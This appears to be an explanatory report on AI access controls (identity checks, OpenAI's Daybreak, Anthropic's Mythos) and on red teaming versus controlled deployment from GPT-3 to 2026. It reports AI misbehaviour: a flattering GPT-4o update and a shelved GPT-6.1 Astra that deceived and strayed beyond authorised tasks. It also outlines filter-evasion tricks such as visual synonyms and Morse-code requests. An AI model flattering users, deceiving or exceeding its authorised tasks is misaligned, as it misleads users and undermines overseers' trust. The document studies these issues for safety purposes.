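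Monitoring depends on having text to examine. On the day TechCrunch reported the end of pre-launch review, OpenAI introduced a 30-day limit on keeping API customers' data and offered some customers stricter terms. These changes improved privacy but gave investigators less history to search for slow or occasional abuse. The same conflict returned in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide how much privacy to allow customers who used their models' most dangerous capabilities.

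### Identity checks

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a form of vetting based on customers' identity. *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (Singh, 2025) reported that organisations might need a government-issued identity document to use some future models through the API. OpenAI said it aimed to reduce unsafe use.

The process has since become stricter. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may check a business against official registration or tax records and ask an individual for a physical document and a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for someone to return after a ban. In 2020 a start-up could get past the queue by emailing OpenAI's staff directly, but staff now cannot override a failed check.

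An identity check reveals little about what someone intends to do. A criminal with a valid passport can pass it, though a real name makes them easier to trace. OpenAI therefore also requires separate approval for some models.

### Trusted access for cybersecurity and biology

It is difficult to restrict cybersecurity requests by purpose because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code. The person asking may want to repair the code or break into a system that uses it. Refusing everyone would obstruct the people who fix software, so OpenAI began relaxing its restrictions for users it had verified.

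OpenAI also expected rivals to offer models with similar abilities soon, including some that anyone could download. It argued that defenders should get its strongest tools first. Competition is a documented influence on OpenAI's access policy in this case, but no such influence is documented for 2022.

In April OpenAI expanded the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refused fewer security requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains that the company wanted to base access on automated checks and objective evidence instead of manual decisions, and did not think it should decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves".

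The current version of the scheme, Daybreak, still leaves OpenAI a good deal of discretion. It considers an applicant's identity, intended use and risk, and whether they can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Daybreak has two levels:

- Daybreak Blue makes some general models less likely to refuse defensive work, such as analysing malware. Individuals can apply if they are adults with a paid account, verify their identity and use a physical security key to sign in.
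- Daybreak Red adds specialised models and supports riskier work, such as writing code to exploit a flaw during an authorised test. Only organisations can apply, and the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a further approval.

Customers cannot pass either kind of access on to their own users. This rule avoids the problem OpenAI had with AI Dungeon, where thousands of strangers reached GPT-3 through one approved customer. It also rules out many useful products, although OpenAI has a separate partner programme for public-facing services.

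OpenAI set up similar controls for biology. *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (Tarre, 2026) reported in April that the company was offering a specialised research model to qualified American customers. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, applicants need a legitimate scientific purpose, secure systems and a named person responsible for safety, and they have to pass a government ID check.

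A separate scheme covers biological work with OpenAI's general models and comes closest to the old application review. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation may use its access only for the purposes described in its approved application. It must tell OpenAI if the information in the application changes, and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can again compare an organisation's behaviour with its stated purpose, which is now part of a contract. The terms also require precautions against employees who misuse their access, since checking an organisation does not establish that everyone in it is trustworthy.

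### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 but did not offer to the public. It is a general-purpose model, but it had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison (2026) thought the restriction sounded necessary because software makers needed time to prepare.

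Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes how the company gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 more. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the added organisations worked in fields including power, healthcare and communications.

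A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards for general use, and restricted Mythos 5 to vetted users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows.

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the American government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. The ban exposed a gap in Anthropic's vetting. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it had to switch both models off for everyone. *Fable's return and fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the government allowed selected organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted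 the controls four days later.

Anthropic made the split between Fable and Mythos explicit with the next version. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable to look for vulnerabilities, but requests to write exploits go to a less capable model. Vetted users of Mythos face fewer restrictions in their field.

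By November 2026 Anthropic was offering the latest version, Mythos 5.2, to vetted security teams and life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that customers' data must be kept for 30 days by default so that the company can monitor safety. Anthropic is also developing a system to monitor data in the customer's own storage. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* states that the company has the right to review, narrow or withdraw approval.

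### Comparing the new gates with the old one

| Scheme | Check on the person or organisation | Check on the purpose | Capability it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 waitlist and application review, 2020–2022 | Contact details and company, with weak proof of identity | Detailed review of each application before launch | The whole API, whatever its use |
| OpenAI's organisation verification, from 2025 | Identity documents, business records or both | Sometimes asks about intended use | Certain models and features |
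| OpenAI's Daybreak, 2026 | Identity and other evidence of trust | Authorised security work | Fewer refusals and specialised security models |
| OpenAI's biology access, 2026 | Identity, affiliation and authority to apply | Only the research in the approved application | Fewer limits on biological work |
| Anthropic's Mythos programmes, 2026 | Vetting of organisations and professionals | Defensive security or life sciences | Fewer safeguards on its strongest model |

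In 2020 OpenAI reviewed applications by their purpose and put a keyword extractor through the same approval process as a companion chatbot. Newer schemes restrict access to specific dangerous capabilities, so most customers never encounter them. They also check identity much more carefully. Jason Rohrer launched Project December with a borrowed login, which would be far harder if the account required a physical security key.

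Vetting still gives the companies considerable power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that they both decide which security firms get the best tools and make money from that access. A firm they refuse may be unable to match a competitor they accept. OpenAI's preference for objective criteria would reduce this problem if applicants could see how it weighed those criteria, but one criterion, "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", is still a matter of judgement.

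OpenAI also requires approval for some uses, regardless of the model. Its October 2025 usage policies required approval for national security and intelligence work, and on 20 November 2026 it extended the requirement to law enforcement. Businesses that give other people direct access to its models now need approval too, but developers who only use a model to power an application's features do not.

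## How controlled deployment compared with adversarial testing, and what later red teaming took from it

The access schemes of 2026 work only if a company knows which capabilities are dangerous before customers get them. When OpenAI opened the GPT-3 API in June 2020, it knew little about which of the model's capabilities were dangerous, and it learned about misuse mainly by watching customers. Red teamers looking for faults before launch would probably have found some of them sooner, but they would also have missed some of what customers did.

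### Comparing the two methods

| | Controlled deployment of GPT-3 | Adversarial testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes the failure | Customers with aims of their own, or innocent users by accident | Testers who are trying to cause it |
| Behaviour covered | Whatever people happen to do | Whatever testers think of and have time to try |
| When the developer finds out | After people have used the model, if at all | While the developer can still change or withhold the model |
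| Who bears the harm | Users and bystanders | Mainly the testers |
| Can the developer estimate a rate? | Yes, from a random sample of traffic | Not for ordinary use |

Unlike a red teamer, an abuser has no reason to report a weakness. In 2020, whoever ran the Reddit bot found a way past Philosopher AI's captcha, and the developer learned of the flaw only after readers became suspicious.

Testers, however, have to think of a misuse before they can try it. Customers used GPT-3 to act out racist fantasies and promote dubious medical products, neither of which had featured prominently in OpenAI's risk assessments. A red team working from those assessments could easily have overlooked these uses too. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a 2023 report on the safety of a successor to GPT-3, acknowledges that the company's outside testers tended to have ties to English-speaking Western countries and a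 lot of higher education or industry experience. OpenAI thought its choice of testers probably favoured the risks that already worried academics and AI companies.

Testers can also try things that no customer has a reason to try. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran a preliminary test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. It concluded that GPT-4 probably could not do so yet.

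Some controls are difficult to test before launch. Ahmad and colleagues compare the versions of a model that red teamers might receive. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but it may behave differently from the finished product. Even a nearly finished version may lack the systems that enforce policy and detect abuse. Only the released product includes everything, and by then users already have it. A red team testing GPT-3 in May 2020 could therefore have learned much more about the text it would write than about whether OpenAI would catch a spammer. OpenAI could have tested application review separately by having staff submit deceptive applications.

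People harmed by a deployed model may never have agreed to take part in an experiment. The AskReddit users who wrote heartfelt replies to a bot's story of recovering from suicidal thoughts did not know that GPT-3 was involved. Red teamers know they are testing a model, but the work can still harm them. Ahmad and colleagues warn that thinking like an attacker and reading harmful text can harm testers psychologically, especially those from the groups under attack. A red team can also endanger the public if it finds a new way to misuse a model and the method leaks before the developer has blocked it.

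### What a sample of outputs can and cannot rule out

A company with customers can measure how often its model fails by checking a random sample of their traffic. Suppose OpenAI had drawn 10,000 outputs at random and found no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If a fraction *p* of all outputs are failures, the chance of drawing 10,000 good ones in a row is (1 − *p*)^10,000. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

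(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0003

The limit is about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were any higher, at least 95% of such samples would contain a failure. For large samples, the limit after *n* outputs with no failures is about 3/*n*.

If reviewers found no failures in a sample of 10,000 outputs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. In March 2021, GPT-3 generated 4.5 billion words a day, or 22.5 million outputs if each was 200 words long. At that volume, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 6,750 failures a day. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million, OpenAI's staff would have had to read about 3 million outputs without finding a failure.

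The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to about 6 in 10,000. They might miss more than half of fraud cases, because a scam email can look like ordinary business correspondence. The result applies only to the people who were using the API when OpenAI took the sample. OpenAI could have learned little from a private beta sample about the customers who arrived after the waitlist ended.

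Adversarial testing can show that a model is capable of causing harm, but it doesn't measure how much harm occurs in ordinary use. If a red teamer gets a convincing phishing email from GPT-3 on the third attempt, the model can clearly write one. That result doesn't establish what share of GPT-3's emails are fraudulent or how often fraudsters' attempts succeed. The amount of harm in ordinary use depends on how often people attempt it and how often the attempts work. For example, if one request in 100,000 is an attempt at fraud and half of those attempts work, then 5 requests in a million produce a usable scam. Red teamers can roughly estimate the success rate if they are about as skilled and persistent as real criminals, but OpenAI needs usage data to find out how often people attempt fraud.

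For rare but severe harms, a red team's single success may be more useful than a clean sample. If a company knows of one prompt that reliably produces instructions for a weapon, it has enough reason to act, however often the behaviour occurs. OpenAI acknowledged the limits of such examples when it described GPT-4's faults. It said it had chosen its examples to illustrate particular dangers, and called for better measurements of how common the behaviour was.

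### The case for learning from deployment

OpenAI releases a model, learns from how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next one, an approach it calls iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of OpenAI's principles, ties the value of this approach to how gradually AI improves. With gradual improvement, people's experience with today's model helps them prepare for the next, and society has time to adapt. Lessons from weak models would be much less useful if very powerful AI arrived in one jump.

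The GPT-3 API provides some good evidence for iterative deployment. Customers misused the model in ways that OpenAI had not anticipated, and customer traffic greatly improved OpenAI's content classifier. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* recommends auditing models before and after deployment, because some of their effects may not be detectable beforehand.

This evidence shows that OpenAI needed to observe people using its models, but not that testing before release was unnecessary or that OpenAI needed so many users to learn what it did. The team that built the classifier labelled about 60,000 texts from customers' traffic for one of its main experiments. OpenAI might have collected enough varied text from a smaller group of customers, although that group would have included fewer abusers.

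Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* makes a different argument, about how to let people use an AI system without giving them the means to copy or modify it. Shevlane compares this with laboratories that print DNA to order, which can serve biologists while refusing to print a sequence that might help someone make a bioweapon.

Shevlane argues that developers who publish a model cannot block only its harmful uses by withholding information about it, because anyone who knows enough to use the model can also misuse it. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose replies were often offensive. The researchers published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Determined users could find substitutes online, but other people could not use the chatbot at all.

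An interface avoids this problem because the developer can permit some uses, refuse others, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. But Shevlane addresses how to give people access to a model, not how to decide when it is ready for them. Withdrawing access also doesn't remove text that people have already copied, so OpenAI could shut down an account that wrote propaganda but could not delete the propaganda from other people's websites.

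### Objections and replies

OpenAI learned from deploying GPT-3, but people outside the company bore much of the risk. In a 2022 Vox article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the reporter recalls asking Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI policy researcher, the year before whether it made sense for scholars to test GPT-3 for bias while companies were already using it commercially. Agarwal replied that OpenAI had so far done the two in parallel, and added, "And maybe that should change for future models."

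OpenAI's answer to the objection is to start with few users and expand as it learns. This limits how many people might be harmed, but it protects bystanders less well than users because one approved application can reach millions of strangers, as AI Dungeon and the Reddit bot showed. Testing first would have delayed useful products and cost OpenAI some revenue, but it would have prevented at least some of these harms.

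Learning from deployment is also unacceptable if one failure could be catastrophic. A company can correct a rude chatbot after the first complaint, but correcting a model would not undo a death it caused. OpenAI agrees that the risks of some future models may become unacceptable despite their benefits. It says it might then test them in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release something the AI has made instead of the AI itself. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which models are too dangerous to study through public deployment.

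GPT-3 was not powerful enough for there to be a strong case for restricting access to it, but even in 2020 one bad conversation could have caused irreversible harm. In a mock counselling session run by Nabla, GPT-3 encouraged suicide. OpenAI could have run a similar test before launch without putting anyone at risk.

Another objection is that structured access gives private companies too much power. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* points out that the few companies able to build such models are mostly Western, while their products affect people everywhere. Outsiders can study a model more thoroughly if they can download it.

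Shevlane replies that publishing a model does not give the public power over it, because each person becomes free to use the model as they like but nobody gains a say in how others use it. Wider access may also help those who are already powerful. He argues by analogy that if everyone could buy handcuffs, police officers would still be the people with the legal right to make arrests. Similarly, an employer can use AI to monitor workers, but a worker cannot simply start monitoring the employer.

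The handcuffs comparison is persuasive about surveillance but less so about language models, which also let small companies and individuals do work that once required a large staff. Shevlane's better answer is that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access and require companies to let outside researchers study their models. He also suggests a central organisation that would host models from many developers and apply the same standards to all. Developers and governments could set up these arrangements, but none existed for GPT-3, so customers and researchers had to rely on OpenAI.

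Releasing a model can also encourage competitors, even when the company controls access. In its risk document for the image generator DALL-E 2, quoted in the Vox article, OpenAI acknowledged that even a harmless demonstration could lead others to invest more in similar technology. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how its launch plans might speed up a race between developers. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model less than it had publicised GPT-3 would slow the race. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work and did not wait another six.

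### Testing around Codex

In July 2021 OpenAI published *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, its paper on Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained to write code. The paper includes far more testing for misuse than OpenAI's GPT-3 paper did.

The researchers tested whether Codex could write malicious programs. It performed poorly on some kinds of attack code but easily wrote a routine that encrypts every file in a folder, which could form part of ransomware. They also found that it was worse than simple existing tools at detecting security flaws, and no better than ordinary language models at writing phishing messages. They concluded that Codex did not make it materially easier to start creating malware.

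Codex was unlikely to recommend malicious software packages overall. But if a programmer began to misspell a package's name, Codex might complete the misspelling, and criminals sometimes publish harmful packages under such names. An attacker could publish one and wait for a careless Codex user to make the mistake, without using Codex themselves.

One of the team's tests measured a failure rate instead of looking for a single example. The researchers generated about 30,000 samples from Codex models of different sizes, using five prompts that asked for code to set up encryption, and used a program to check for settings that experts agree are unsafe. A significant fraction of the samples were clearly insecure, and larger models were not reliably better. The test is a good measure of how Codex responds to those five prompts, but OpenAI would also have needed to know what programmers ask for to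 estimate how much insecure code it would produce in practice.

When prompted about religion, Codex associated Islam with terrorism in code comments, much as GPT-3 did in prose. But Codex users tended to write more precise and neutral prompts than GPT-3 users. The researchers tentatively concluded that harmful text would be less common with Codex, based on observation of users, but that the worst cases would probably be just as bad, based on deliberate testing.

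OpenAI also developed a more systematic way to look for risks. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company analysed the technical, social, political and economic hazards of deploying Codex. Hazard analysis comes from safety engineering, where engineers work out how a system could cause harm before deciding how to prevent it. The Codex paper still recommended dealing with misuse through controls like those of the GPT-3 API.

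### Outside testers for DALL-E 2

In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for faults in DALL-E 2, about two months before announcing its preview, according to the Vox article. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes these early efforts as mostly manual.

The testers found that they could get sexual images past OpenAI's defences by using what Ahmad and colleagues call visual synonyms, which are words for something that looks like the forbidden thing. For instance, a filter that blocks requests for blood may allow a request for a pool of red liquid. OpenAI strengthened its defences before deploying the system, whereas it had applied the toxicity filter to GPT-3 after the tweet generator caused a scandal.

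OpenAI still relied on a small first release to find other problems. Jang reported that by 18 May it had improved its text filters and was ready to add up to 1,000 people a week. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a later change that made the system show a more varied group of people when a user asked for, say, a picture of a firefighter without mentioning race or gender. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. According to a *New Scientist* article listed in the AI Incident Database, the system did this by adding words such as "black" or "female" to some prompts.

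For DALL-E 2, OpenAI combined red teaming with controlled deployment. It used red teaming to find ways around its filters before launch, then used the preview to learn what happened when people made millions of pictures.

### Expert testing of GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, more than 50 outside experts tested early versions on subjects including cybersecurity, disinformation, chemistry, nuclear risks, law and healthcare. OpenAI first guessed where the greatest risks lay, then had people test those areas, added safeguards and tested again, over several rounds.

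The experts found that an early version could give detailed guidance on illegal activities, help plan attacks and find websites selling illegal goods. It was not much better at hacking than previous models, but could make some parts of a cyberattack cheaper, such as tricking people into revealing information. OpenAI said the findings led to further safety research and helped it choose which automatic tests to build and judge which safeguards worked best.

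The main change to the model was in training. OpenAI had already used people's rankings of answers to train InstructGPT. For GPT-4 it added another signal, which worked as follows:

1. OpenAI gave the model a prompt, such as a request for help with a crime, and the model wrote an answer.
2. A second copy of GPT-4 compared the answer with written rules and classified it, for example as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, harmful content or a safe reply.
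3. OpenAI's training program rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones.

Most of the prompts for this came from customers' use of OpenAI's products, with their consent. OpenAI added others written by red teamers and by its own models. It had GPT-4 rewrite harmful requests as similar but acceptable ones, so that the model would not refuse everything that sounded suspicious.

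OpenAI reported that the released version of GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. On prompts that Gehman and colleagues collected in 2020, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These are large improvements, but both results come from chosen prompts, and the proportion of harmful answers in everyday use could be much higher or lower.

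Testing did not find or fix everything. OpenAI's report shows several jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that still worked on the released version. It also credits Shane Jones, a software engineer outside the project, with first pointing out publicly that GPT-4 would sometimes forward image requests written in Morse code that it refused in English. More than 50 experts had worked on the model, but apparently they had missed this trick or OpenAI had not fixed it.

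### Red teaming becomes routine

In September 2023 OpenAI set up its Red Teaming Network, a standing group of outside specialists. OpenAI (2023) said it wanted experts to help at various stages of development, not only before major launches, and called red teaming an integral part of iterative deployment. Members can test public models as well as new ones, although their findings may stay confidential indefinitely.

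OpenAI continued to combine testing with small releases. Its *GPT-4V System Card* (2023) covers the version of GPT-4 that could analyse images. From March 2023 the company worked with Be My Eyes, which makes tools for visually impaired people, on a program that describes users' surroundings. OpenAI used what it learned from these early users, along with expert red teaming, to prepare for a wider release. Blind users could show where the model's descriptions were unhelpful, while red teamers could concentrate on misuse.

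Ahmad and colleagues describe several other cases in which testing changed a product. Red teamers found that GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked. OpenAI created safeguards to keep the model to an approved voice and tests to detect deviations from it. Testers of the image generator DALL-E 3 found gaps in its defences against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on the testers' examples, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system either refused such requests or rewrote them safely.

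Turning testers' discoveries into automatic tests makes them much more useful, because OpenAI can repeat the tests with little effort whenever it changes a model. For GPT-4o image generation, OpenAI (2025) did this on a larger scale, turning thousands of red teamers' conversations into a test set and measuring how often the system produced forbidden images and how often it refused harmless requests. The resulting rates apply only to the attacks in the set, not to new methods that attackers invent.

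Ahmad and colleagues warn that human testing may become harder as models improve, because testers will need more expertise to judge whether an answer is dangerous. For example, few of the people who can recognise a racist insult could tell whether a set of laboratory instructions would work.

### What came from GPT-3 and what came from elsewhere

OpenAI's later red teaming resembles its management of the GPT-3 API in several ways. The company's documents establish some direct connections, but other similarities probably have different origins. Ahmad and colleagues write that the preliminary risk assessments for GPT-3 and Codex "laid the groundwork" for later external red teaming, but they do not say which parts of those assessments OpenAI carried over.

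There is good evidence that OpenAI used its content rules to decide what to test. It built automatic tests for GPT-4 around categories in its content policy, including hate speech and advice on self-harm, and Ahmad and colleagues list previous policy problems among the things that can guide red teaming. For background on harmful content, the GPT-4 report cites both the March 2022 account of GPT-3 misuse and a 2021 survey of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, so OpenAI's experience was not the only source. Testing also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and self-replication, which had little to do with what GPT-3's customers had done.

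Classifiers are the clearest example of what later work took from controlled deployment. OpenAI used its moderation classifier, trained partly on API customers' text, to measure how often GPT-4 produced forbidden content. It also used classifiers from the same research to remove erotic material from GPT-4's training data.

OpenAI's 2022 account gives GPT-3's private beta as an example of starting with few users, and the GPT-4 report cites that account for its deployment strategy. The practice is older than the API. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and software companies had long tested products on small groups. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* documents a more specific connection between two later products. The company drew on its work with DALL-E 2 and on results from early users for DALL-E 3's lists of blocked words.

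Some of the people who worked on GPT-3 or studied it were later involved in red teaming. Agarwal worked on the GPT-3 paper, the 2022 account and the 2024 paper on external red teaming. Pamela Mishkin worked on the last two and on the risk studies of Codex and DALL-E 2. Some outsiders who had studied GPT-3 also tested GPT-4. OpenAI's list of GPT-4 red teamers includes Andrew Lohn, who had worked on CSET's disinformation study, and Maarten Sap, who co-wrote RealToxicityPrompts. These people could apply what they had learned about GPT-3 to later tests, but their names alone don't show which ideas they used.

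OpenAI would very probably have adopted red teaming without ever selling GPT-3. The definition of red teaming in its GPT-4 report comes from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which predated the API and drew on security practice. The report also cites 2022 work by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, who used red teaming to reduce harmful output, and by Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, who used one language model to find faults in another. The API did give OpenAI better classifiers and a more realistic idea of what ordinary abusers want.

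### Failures and tests in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The model praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. It had mentioned this tendency, known as sycophancy, in a footnote to the GPT-4 report two years earlier.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a sycophantic model update got past several kinds of testing. The results of the company's automatic tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

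The episode weakens the case for relying on deployment alone. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this might have contributed to the flattery. People often like being told that they are right, so they could rate flattering answers highly. A trial with real users did not reveal the problem for the same reason. An ordinary search for jailbreaks would not have found it either, because the model flattered users without being tricked into it. The testers who had doubts noticed the problem by talking to the model and judging its answers themselves. OpenAI said it would give such judgements more weight and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

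Reuters reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, confirmed that it had missed the company's standards. Ahmad and colleagues had thanked Jain in 2024 for work on red teaming and related tests.

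Testing before release can catch a deceptive model, which the GPT-3 controls could not. Reviewing customers' applications would have been little help with GPT-6.1 Astra, since an honest customer with a harmless product could still have received a deceptive model. The decision also meant giving up a planned launch, which is better evidence that the tests mattered than a report listing faults in a model that OpenAI released anyway. But OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision, so outsiders again had to rely mostly on its account.

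In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, had agreed to assess its work from within the company. They can publish their conclusions independently, although OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Researchers who studied GPT-3 through the Academic Access Program could also publish their findings, but they saw only the model's replies. Each new assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, so a problem outside all four scopes could still go unexamined.
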